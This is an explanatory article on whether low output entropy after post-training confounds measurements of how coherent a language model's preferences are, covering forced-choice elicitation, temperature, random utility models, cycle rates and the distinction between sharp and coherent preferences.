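# Low output entropy as a confound in measuring how coherent a language model's preferences are

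## How a language model's preferences are elicited and scored

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers by offering them choices and recording what they pick. Economists and psychologists developed the method for people, and in recent years researchers have applied it to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They have a model choose between two options at a time, across many pairs. If a single ranking or scale of value could account for all the picks, they call the model's preferences coherent.

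Researchers study models' preferences for different reasons. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, point out that a model with favourite tasks might steer users towards them or work less hard on others, and that preferences may bear on whether AI systems have a welfare worth protecting. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, worry about delegation, because a model given an investment decision must also settle every tradeoff that the instructions left open. None of this requires a view on what goes on inside the model, since to "prefer" A in this literature usually means only being disposed to choose it.

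### From a question to a choice probability

The standard instrument is the forced choice, a question that allows only two answers. A typical one looks like this:

> Which would you prefer?
>
> Option A: You receive a kayak.
>
> Option B: You receive a horse.
>
> Answer with only "A" or "B".

Both prizes come from the list of 500 outcomes in Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). Several later studies borrowed its procedure. The options can vary widely. Buchanan and Foster offered investment portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% against one with 12% and 20%. Wang and colleagues offered pairs of tasks and made the model carry out the one it picked, so that the choice had a consequence.

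A single answer is weak evidence of a model's preference, because the same model may answer "A" now and "B" a minute later. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to them. When the model must answer with a single letter, one such draw determines its choice. Researchers therefore estimate the choice probability, which is how likely the model is to pick option A over option B when asked the same question again.

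Researchers measure the probability that a model chooses option A over option B in two ways. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, they can read the exact probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" from a single pass through the model. Companies with closed models usually hide these probabilities, so researchers ask the question repeatedly and count the answers. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) also counted answers in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, although their Llama models were open. They gave each model each pair of gambles under ten random seeds. Counting is less precise because ten answers can only yield a multiple of one tenth, and researchers can't tell from ten identical answers whether the true probability is 0.95 or 0.9999.

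When researchers read preferences directly from token probabilities, the probabilities of "A" and "B" may not add up to one, because the model can also produce other tokens. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 put roughly a quarter of its probability on tokens besides "A" and "B", while several other models put almost none there. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the probability of "A" by the sum of the two probabilities. They also show each pair of options in both orders, or randomize the order, because many models have a position bias, a tendency to pick the option in a particular position regardless of its content.

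### Base models and assistants

The models that answer such questions have usually gone through two stages of training. In the first, called pre-training, developers train a model on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the resulting model a base model. A base model is trained only to continue text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows one continuing the text of an instruction instead of following it.

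Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes three common steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good responses. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of responses and trains the model to favor the better one in each pair. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own responses and rewards the good ones.

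A base model may not answer a preference question at all. When Song and colleagues tested base models and assistants side by side, some base models rambled, so the researchers had to restrict every model to a single token that named one of the two gambles. Many studies avoid this problem by testing only assistants. Wang and colleagues tested twenty assistants and list the lack of a base-model comparison among their limitations.

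### What temperature does to two options

Between the scores and the random draw sits a setting called temperature, written T. The model's software divides every score by T before it converts the scores into probabilities. With only two permitted answers, whose scores are s(A) and s(B), the choice probability is

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)/T) / [exp(s(A)/T) + exp(s(B)/T)]

The formula looks simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, positive values favour A and negative values favour B. Taking the log-odds of the expression above leaves

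log-odds = [s(A) − s(B)] / T

So temperature only divides the log-odds. If a model picks A with probability 0.6 at T = 1, its odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and its log-odds are about 0.405. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds to 0.81, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. At T = 0.1 the log-odds are 4.05 and the probability is 0.98. The last column of the table gives the choice entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pick is, from zero bits for a certainty to one bit for an even chance.

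| Temperature | Log-odds | Probability of picking A | Choice entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 4.05 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The model is the same in every row, and it favors A in all of them, because dividing A's positive lead in score by a positive temperature leaves the lead positive. A model's majority choice is the option it picks more than half the time. In a single-token answer, temperature changes how often the model picks its majority choice, but not which option that is. In the limit of zero temperature, the model always picks the higher-scoring option, however small its lead.

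This rule holds for one-token answers. As *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, a model with reasoning switched on writes many tokens of reasoning before answering, and temperature also affects the sampling of each of those tokens. The final choice probability can no longer be calculated from a single pair of scores.

### Orders, cycles and utility functions

Choice theory, a branch of economics and philosophy, starts from two conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When both conditions hold, the options can be ranked, possibly with ties.

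An ordinal utility function U can represent any ranking of finitely many options. It gives each option a number such that U(A) is greater than U(B) exactly when the chooser prefers A to B. "Ordinal" means that only the order of the numbers matters. If a model ranks three options, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 describe its ranking as well as 100, 7 and 0 do.

No utility function can represent a preference cycle. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A utility function would need U(A) > U(B), U(B) > U(C) and U(C) > U(A), which together imply U(A) > U(A), and that is impossible. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports such a cycle in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, the model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive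 rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The classic objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, and a dealer gives her C in exchange for A and ten cents, then B for C and A for B at the same price. She ends up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument is contested because it assumes that she will always pay something for a preferred swap, no matter what she has already lost. A simpler objection is that her preferences give her no guidance when she must take one of the three stamps, because whichever she takes, she prefers another.

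All these definitions assume that a chooser either prefers one option to another or doesn't, but a language model gives probabilities. Song and colleagues point out that transitivity is an algebraic statement with no random variables in it, so researchers have to decide what it should mean for a chooser whose answers vary. A natural translation, which Buchanan and Foster adopt, is to say that the model prefers A to B when A is its majority choice. They add that a model's scores within one prompt are plain numbers, which always form an order, so a cycle can only appear across separate prompts, when the model compares A with B in one, B with C in the next and A with C in a third. Coherence tests are meant to establish whether those separate answers reflect one stable order.

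### Random utility models

The other way to deal with answers that change is to include the variation in the theory. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value, every new question adds random noise to each option's value, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. The fixed values determine the order of preference, but the noise sometimes leads the chooser to pick the lower-valued option.

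The two versions in common use differ in the shape of the noise. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, the values θ give the choice probability through the logistic curve:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θ(A) − θ(B)]))

Here the log-odds are simply the difference θ(A) − θ(B). The psychologist L. L. Thurstone's model of 1927 uses normally distributed noise, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each option:

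P(A over B) = Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ²(A) + σ²(B)])

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Giving every option its own variance lets the model be vague about some outcomes and definite about others. A stricter version fixes all the variances at one, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does, and the denominator becomes √2.

Buchanan and Foster show that a language model's rule for sampling its next token is exactly a random utility model, with the token scores as the values and temperature as the size of the noise. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice, includes an explicit noise scale in the same place in the logistic formula. Choices reveal only the ratio of the value gap to the noise scale. A model that picks A 98% of the time may have a wide gap and ordinary noise, or a narrow gap and very little noise,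 and no number of answers to that one question can distinguish the two cases. The usual Bradley-Terry fit sets the noise scale to one by convention, so a change in noise appears as a change in the fitted gap. The model in the table above would get a gap of 0.41 at T = 1 and 4.05 at T = 0.1.

To fit either formula, researchers find the values that make the recorded answers most probable. They rarely ask about every pair, since 500 options make 124,750 pairs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses 12,500 comparisons, in five rounds that match each option with five partners. The fitted values then predict the model's choices on the remaining pairs. The procedure returns values for any set of answers, even coin flips, so a fitted scale is no evidence that the model has meaningful preferences, and researchers need a score to assess that.

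### Cycle rate and utility fit

The first of the two usual scores is the cycle rate. Researchers take sets of three options with all three pairwise comparisons and report the share that form a preference cycle. A lower rate indicates more coherent preferences. Studies differ in how they identify cycles, and the difference is important. Wang and colleagues looked for cycles in the observed outcomes, which are subject to random variation from sampling. Buchanan and Foster compared choice probabilities, so only the majority choice in each pair counted.

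Utility fit, the second score, measures how well a fitted random utility model predicts the model's choices, preferably choices held out from the fitting. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of preferences among films, reports both scores. To measure fit, it splits the pairs into five parts, fits the Bradley-Terry values on four, and predicts the choices in the fifth, repeating this until each part has been predicted once. Some researchers require a minimum score before continuing an experiment. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) required a fitted utility scale to predict at least 85% of held-out choices, and all 28 scales did.

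Both scores are meant to measure how coherent a model's preferences are, but they can also improve just because the model's answers have become more predictable. Suppose two models rank the same options in the same order, but in every pair the first picks the higher-ranked option 60% of the time and the second picks it 98% of the time. Their majority choices are the same for every pair, so the same ordinal utility function describes both. An observer who knew that order perfectly would still predict only 60% of the first model's individual answers, compared with 98% of the second's, and the first model's answers would form cycles far more often. As the table showed, changing the temperature is enough to move a choice probability from 60% to 98%.

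## How post-training lowers the entropy of a model's answers

Lowering the temperature makes a model's choices more predictable without changing which options it favors. Post-training usually makes choices more predictable too, but it can also change which options the model favors. Much of the evidence comes from studies of stories, summaries and maths problems, where "entropy" often means something other than choice entropy.

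### Three quantities called entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random outcome is, so its meaning depends on what counts as the outcome.

- **Per-token entropy** treats each next token as an outcome. Researchers compute the entropy at every position and average it over a long text.
- **Answer entropy** ignores the wording. The model reasons its way to an answer many times, and researchers count how often each final answer comes up.
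- **Choice entropy** concerns the pick in a forced choice. For a choice probability P it equals −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) bits.

Choice entropy is the one that matters for preference studies, because researchers compute cycle rates and utility fit from the model's choices. Per-token entropy can be a poor guide to choice entropy. Suppose a model always answers with the same twenty-token sentence, except for one token that names either of two options with equal probability. Per-token entropy then averages 0.05 bits, while choice entropy is one bit, the maximum for two options. A model that words its reasoning differently every time but always chooses "B" has high per-token entropy and zero choice entropy.

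Answer entropy is more closely related to choice entropy. If a model reasons before choosing between two options, the entropy of its final answers is its choice entropy. But most measurements of answer entropy come from maths, where training rewards the one correct answer, and preference questions, such as whether a kayak is better than a horse, have no correct answer.

### More predictable text

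*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) is the most detailed study of per-token entropy. It converts the entropy into a "branching factor", exp(H/N), where H is the total entropy, in natural-log units, of a text N tokens long. A branching factor of 4 means the text is as unpredictable as if the model had picked among four equally likely tokens at every step.

The study compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with their post-trained versions on tasks that included exam questions, news writing, stories and the continuation of random strings. For each prompt, it drew 50 samples at temperature 1, keeping only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. Post-training cut the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, by a factor of 2 to 5. At the first few positions the drop was sometimes tenfold, from about 12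 to 1.2.

The tenfold figure should not be applied directly to a forced choice, even though the first token is the answer, because an assistant can have one habitual opening without having one habitual preference. Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers models towards stock phrases such as "Sure", after which even a base model's text is fairly predictable. They tested this with "nudging", in which the base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of the text, but the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word whenever the base model's likeliest next token had a low probability. Most nudges came early, and the branching factor fell. Some of that drop may be built into the procedure, since the small model supplied words exactly where the large model's next token was hard to predict. Still, if a few borrowed words cause much of the drop, a good part of the effect concerns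 the format of a reply, which an instruction to answer with only "A" or "B" has already fixed.

The fall in per-token entropy is well established. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) also reports a lower branching factor after instruction tuning in all 12 of its comparisons. The training stage with the largest effect varies. In story writing, Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42.3% and direct preference optimization lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference optimization had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

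Training data probably explains some of this variation. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning, using the checkpoints that the developers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 released after every stage. The "Think" version, which first imitates the reasoning of two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in preference optimization. The "Instruct" version, which learned from more varied sources, lost 38% and 23% at those stages. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the diversity on average. The same checkpoints could be used to track μ-decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| under a fitted utility model.

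### More predictable final answers

Reinforcement learning can still sharply narrow the range of a model's final answers. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), Kim, Shrestha and colleagues studied two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, before and after training that rewarded correct solutions to maths problems. Each model answered each question 256 times. The researchers grouped the responses by final answer, right or wrong, and computed the entropy over the groups.

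Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, even on questions that the base model had almost never solved. On those hard questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model had solved 18 of the test questions between one and four times in 256 attempts. After training, it failed every attempt at three of them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm, which learns from the difference between good and bad responses to the same question. When every response is wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so the updates come from easier questions and affect the hard ones only as a side effect.

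So a model can become more consistent without becoming more correct. The same experiment also shows that training did more than concentrate probability on the answers the model already favored. If that were all it did, the accuracy of the model's most frequent answer should have stayed about the same. Instead, the 3-billion-parameter model's most frequent answer was correct on 76.5% of the test questions before training and 79.5% afterwards.

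### Forced choices measured directly

The closest 2026 measurements on closed questions concern judgments and arbitrary picks, and they too suggest both effects. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. He read the log-odds of the two answers from the token probabilities, averaged over both orders of the options. Among texts of the same kind, the log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. If the log-odds were centred on zero, a text one standard deviation out would get a probability of 0.55 to 0.63 from a base model and 0.65 to 0.95 from a post-trained one. (Spread is not quite the same thing as sharpness. A model whose log-odds were 5 for every text would be very sharp with no spread at all.)

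The prompts also stated what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should move an ideal observer's log-odds by 2.77. The base models' log-odds moved by 0.18 to 1.40, and those of five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93. Post-training had made these models' log-odds more extreme in response to almost any input.

On average, the answers got worse at telling the texts apart. Laubrock measured this with d′, a signal detection statistic that is zero at chance and, as he computed it, depends only on how the log-odds rank the texts. On identical prompts, d′ fell by 0.34 on average after post-training, and it fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. Dividing all the log-odds by one temperature would not have changed the ranking, and therefore d′. The effect depends on the task, though. Post-training fixed several base models' poor true-or-false answers about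 negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China".

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked language models for a random number and computed the probability of each integer from the model's token probabilities, which removes sampling error. For the range 1 to 30, the instruction-tuned model's answers were less uniform than the base model's in all 15 pairs. Gemma 3 4B went from a nearly even spread to picking 17 with a probability that rounds to 1.000.

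The most likely number changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. In several, the base model's top number was barely ahead, so a small shift could put another number ahead. Qwen3-1.7B is harder to explain that way. Its base version picked 17 with probability 0.178, more than five times the probability under a uniform choice, while the tuned version picked 15 with probability 0.993 and almost never picked 17. Lowering the base model's temperature would have increased the lead of 17 over 15. Some of the change may come from the prompts, since the base models continued a pattern of two worked examples and the tuned models answered in a chat format.

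A more basic problem with comparisons to base models is that a base model's picks may reflect the order of the options. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that its three base models favored the first-listed option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, and it rightly declines to interpret those picks as value preferences. If a post-trained model's answers differ from those of such a base model, post-training has not necessarily changed the model's preferences.

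A base model can be tested by having it complete a sentence. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) does this with brands, using openings such as "If you want a good web browser, I recommend". It found that direct preference optimization raised the probability of brands that were less obvious choices for the base model. Lowering the temperature would have the opposite effect, though this test was not a forced choice.

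In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 post-trained models to choose between pairs of gambles, repeating each question ten times at temperature 1. They measured decisiveness as the share of answers that went to the more frequently chosen gamble, averaged across questions. All the leading models they tested were rather decisive, and those trained to reason were generally more so than conversational ones. The models also scored well above the 360 human participants, but that comparison means little because the researchers pooled the humans into one distribution, so people who were each certain but disagreed with one another would look indecisive as a group.

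### Why training can sharpen a choice or reverse it

Both effects can arise from a standard form of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses and penalizes it for drifting from the model it started as. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A small β penalizes drifting only lightly.

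Take a question with two answers, A and B. Let p₀ be the probability of A before training, p the probability afterwards, and R(A) and R(B) the rewards. Training then tries to maximize

p R(A) + (1 − p) R(B) − β [p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

R(A) − R(B) = β [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

The terms in the bracket are the new and the old log-odds, so

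new log-odds = old log-odds + [R(A) − R(B)]/β

More generally, the best new probability of any response is proportional to its old probability times exp(R/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this result in full, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) calls it standard and proves it another way. The constant of proportionality cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so the rule for log-odds still holds if the model can produce tokens besides "A" and "B".

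Suppose a model picks A with probability 0.6 before training, and β is 0.1. Its log-odds of picking A start at 0.41, and training adds ten times any difference in reward between A and the other option.

| R(A) − R(B) | New log-odds | New probability of A | Choice entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10.41 | 0.99997 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.998 |
| −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.48 | 0.998 |
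| −1 | −9.59 | 0.00007 | 0.001 |

A reward difference of +1 moves the model from a mild preference for A to near certainty, while a difference of −1 makes it nearly certain to choose B. Choice entropy falls to near zero in both cases, so entropy alone cannot distinguish them. Small differences against A make the choice less predictable, and any difference beyond about −0.04 reverses the model's preference.

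Post-training therefore differs from simply lowering the temperature. Temperature only rescales the log-odds, while reward adds to them and can change their sign. They have the same effect only if the reward differences are proportional to the old log-odds, with the same positive factor for every pair. In that case, the reward favors the option the base model already preferred in every pair, even where those preferences contradict each other.

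Real training doesn't fully match the formula, which assumes a fully optimized model and a reward for the exact question being asked. Developers rarely train on questions about kayaks and horses, so training shifts the answers to most preference questions indirectly, through generalization. Some developers also omit the penalty. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 3 had none. Without the penalty, the ideal solution puts all the probability on the answer with the higher reward, however small the difference.

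Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the frequencies in its example answers, without using a reward. If the examples contain only one answer to a kind of question, the model will learn to give it nearly every time. This stage can also change the ranking of answers. Laubrock found that the drop in d′ in OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 was already complete after supervised fine-tuning on one of his sets of texts, which consisted of summaries of textbook chapters.

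### Overconfidence and what temperature can repair

Researchers first noticed the sharpening as a calibration problem. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with probability 0.8 are right 80% of the time. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while a model trained on human preferences was overconfident. Raising that model's temperature corrected much of the overconfidence. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed a similar loss of calibration after post-training.

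Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several more studies in which post-training made calibration worse. It suggests this may happen because the reward models used in training often favor confident responses, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

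The correction can be large. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) calibrated Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-option questions about latitude and arrived at a temperature of 3.3, which lowers an answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.76.

Changing the temperature alone repairs so much that part of what post-training does seems similar to lowering the temperature. But no temperature will restore a majority choice that training has reversed. Preference studies face a further difficulty, because the researchers needed to know which answers were correct to find the value of 3.3, and a preference between a kayak and a horse has no correct answer.

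## The difference between sharp preferences and coherent ones

Preference questions have no correct answers, so researchers have to judge a model's choices against each other. They can measure sharpness, which is how firmly the model makes each choice, and coherence, which is whether the choices form a consistent order. A model can have either property without the other.

### Four imaginary choosers

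The sharpness of a single choice is |2P − 1|, where P is the choice probability. It is 0 for an even chance and 1 for a certainty. A chooser's overall sharpness is the average over all pairs. (μ-decisiveness has the same formula, but takes its probabilities from a fitted utility model instead of measuring them.)

Coherence depends only on the majority choices. It is measured by the smallest number of majority choices whose reversal would remove every preference cycle. If that number is zero, the majority choices already form an order.

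Four imaginary choosers, each facing three options, show that neither property implies the other.

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Sharpness | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered and sharp | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Ordered and unsharp | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cyclic and sharp | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Cyclic and unsharp | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

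Multiplying every log-odds by about 11 turns choice probabilities of 0.6 into 0.99 and 0.4 into 0.01, which makes the preferences sharp without changing the majority choice in any pair. If the majority choices rank A over B over C, replacing the probability of choosing A over C with its complement turns that ranking into a cycle but doesn't change how sharp the preferences are.

The ordered choosers are slightly artificial because neither fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Under that model, a chooser who picks A over B and B over C, each with probability 0.6, would pick A over C with probability 0.69. An ordinal utility function still describes the majority choices of both ordered choosers perfectly.

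Some published measures of rationality mix sharpness with coherence. One is the swap index, which the economists Apesteguia and Ballester proposed in 2015. For choices between pairs, it finds the strict ranking that fits best and adds up the probabilities of picking the lower-ranked option, so a lower score is better. The sharp, cyclic chooser scores 1.01 and the unsharp, ordered chooser scores 1.2, so the cyclic one looks more rational. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, found the same reversal between a chooser who made each choice in a cycle with probability 0.7 and an ordered chooser whose probabilities were all close to one half.

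Their own index counts a strict preference only when the less likely option's probability is less than λ times the other's. The score is the share of λ values between 0 and 1 for which the resulting preferences are transitive. Both ordered choosers score 1, the cyclic and unsharp one 0.67, and the cyclic and sharp one 0.01. Sharpness therefore doesn't raise the score, and it lowers the score further when preferences are cyclic.

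### Completeness, strength and confidence

A forced choice can be sharp even if the chooser had no preference beforehand. A chooser with incomplete preferences may neither rank two options nor be indifferent between them, but must still pick one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models two more answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Some of that may be a trained habit of avoiding commitment, but forced choices can still make a model look more decided than it is.

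Models can also be decisive when nothing settles the question. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models sets of preferences that left some comparisons open. In one check, two models almost never answered that they could not decide, even though they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. The test concerned preferences the researchers supplied, not the models' own.

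Strength of preference is how much better one option is than another. Ok and Tserenjigmid retell an example by the psychologist Amos Tversky that separates it from sharpness. A New Yorker torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome tosses a coin to decide. The same person always chooses the Paris trip with a dollar off over the full-price Paris trip. The choice is therefore perfectly sharp when only a dollar is at stake, even though the choice between two very different holidays is not sharp at all.

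Confidence is the chooser's estimate of how likely they are to be right. Someone who thinks there is a 0.51 probability that A is better should still pick A every time if either mistake would be equally bad. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) distinguishes between the randomness of choices, confidence and payoffs in a formal model where the chooser receives an imperfect signal about which option is better. If the signal is right more often than wrong, less random choices bring higher payoffs, but payoffs can also rise without choices becoming less random.

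### What a probability near one half can mean

A choice probability near one half may reflect indifference, noise, the lack of any settled preference, or a mixture of several firm preference orders. We cannot distinguish these from choices between that pair alone, but other choices can help. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) notes that Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that treating all wavering as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive".

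An indifferent chooser values both options equally. Buchanan and Foster point out that an indifferent model without position bias should give each label a probability of one half. Adding any small bonus to one option should then settle the choice. If a kayak and a horse are equally good, a kayak and ten dollars should beat a horse. The kayak and the horse should also do equally well against any third option.

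When noise hides a small difference in value between two options, a bonus shifts the choice probability gradually, by an amount that depends on the size of the noise. The two options should still do about equally well against a third, because their values are close. Noise is also the natural explanation for rare exceptions to a firm choice. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, consider someone who picks one option over another 99% of the time. Lopsided tie-breaking could produce this, but they find a strict preference with occasional mistakes more plausible.

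When a chooser has no settled preference, a small bonus changes little. A dollar off the Paris trip does not help the New Yorker choose between Paris and Rome. A third option can also reveal that a preference is unsettled. Suppose someone tosses a coin between A and B, and between A and C, but always picks B over C. Indifference cannot explain this, because it would make B and C both as good as A and therefore as good as each other. Ok and Tserenjigmid conclude that such a person is undecided about how A compares with the other two.

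Hard comparisons produce a similar pattern. *Is Complexity the Problem?* gives the example of a person who picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.9, but A over C with probability only 0.6. If the probabilities depended only on differences in value, the choice between A and C should be the sharpest. But the person may rank the options consistently and find A and C hard to compare.

A mixture of firm but different rankings can also produce choice probabilities near one half. If a group picks A 60% of the time, each member may waver, or 60% of the members may always pick A. *Is Complexity the Problem?* describes an experiment in which people chose KitKats over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKats over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Four groups of consistent people could produce exactly these figures. The largest group, 58% of people, would rank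 KitKats first and fruit snacks last, and another 39% would put fruit snacks first.

A single language model could behave like such a group if the wording of a question, or the reasoning the model happens to write, determined which order it followed. Chawla and colleagues found that several orders predict models' choices better than one order with noise. If a model does mix orders, its choices should become sharp and consistent once researchers hold fixed whatever selects the order. A small bonus should have little effect, because each order is firm.

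A mixture of orders can even produce a cycle that none of the orders contains. In any one order, at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true, so in a mixture their probabilities average at most two thirds. The cyclic and unsharp chooser could therefore be a mixture of consistent orders, since its average is 0.6, but the cyclic and sharp chooser could not, since its average is 0.99.

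Whether the first of these is incoherent depends on the definition. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on Kalenscher and colleagues' *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, treat a mixture of orders and a consistent set of majority choices as two different models of transitive preference. Ok and Tserenjigmid object to calling every mixture rational. They imagine a politician who tosses a coin each time to decide whether to speak as a committed republican or as a socialist. Most people would not call this politician consistent, even though each set of views may be. The majority-choice definition also rules out mixtures whose majority choices form a cycle, but it still accepts those whose majority choices form an order.

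### Why choices cannot separate strength from noise

Even exact choice probabilities for every pair leave one ambiguity. Write the logistic choice rule with a separate term α for sensitivity, which is high when noise is low:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[U(A) − U(B)]))

Suppose three options have utilities 3, 2 and 1, and α is 0.405. The chooser then picks the better of two neighboring options with probability 0.6. Utilities of 30, 20 and 10 with an α of 0.0405 give the same probabilities for every pair. So if post-training multiplies all of a model's log-odds by the same number, its preferences may have become stronger or its choices less noisy, and asking about more pairs will not distinguish between the two.

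Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves the point for choices under uncertainty. In the theory he uses, an agent assigns its own probabilities to the possible consequences of each option and prefers the option with the highest average utility. Replacing every utility v with av + b, where a is positive, changes each option's average utility from η to aη + b, because the probabilities sum to one. The b cancels when the agent compares options, and a multiplies the sensitivity α. Sensitivity α with the new utilities therefore gives the same choices as sensitivity aα with the old ones.

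Helzner by convention sets the utility of the worst consequence to 0 and that of the best to 1. Then α is the log-odds of picking a sure best outcome over a sure worst one. This makes α measurable, but we can't tell from α alone what caused it to change. If training doubled every gap in utility, rescaling to this convention would return the gaps to their old size, and the measured α would double instead.

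Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at five temperatures each. On a set of gambles, GPT-4o's estimated α fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. Claude's estimates went up and down without a clear trend, and he treats them as inconclusive.

A low α can reflect noise, but Helzner acknowledges that it can also arise when the agent's choices follow something other than the assumed utilities. The cyclic and sharp chooser is an extreme case. Each of its options wins one pair and loses another by the same margin, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same value and predicts an even chance in every pair. Its μ-decisiveness is therefore zero, although its measured sharpness is 0.98.

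*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) lists several other ways to fix the scale, such as expressing utility in known amounts of money. Once the scale is fixed, researchers can estimate the noise along with the utilities. In simulations, *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) found that the errors in these joint estimates shrank towards zero as the number of questions grew. Fixing the noise at a wrong value instead made the results very sensitive to that value.

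*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a second kind of noise, a fixed chance, regardless of the gap in value, that the model lapses and picks at random. A lapse rate of 2% would cap every choice probability at 0.99.

Econometricians who study shoppers and travelers have long known about this problem, and they call α the scale parameter. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere devised a way to compare two sets of choices by first testing whether the same relative values fit both sets when the scale can differ, and only then testing whether the scales are equal. Researchers could use this procedure on a base model and its post-trained version to distinguish uniform sharpening from a change in relative values, but it would not distinguish stronger preferences from less noise.

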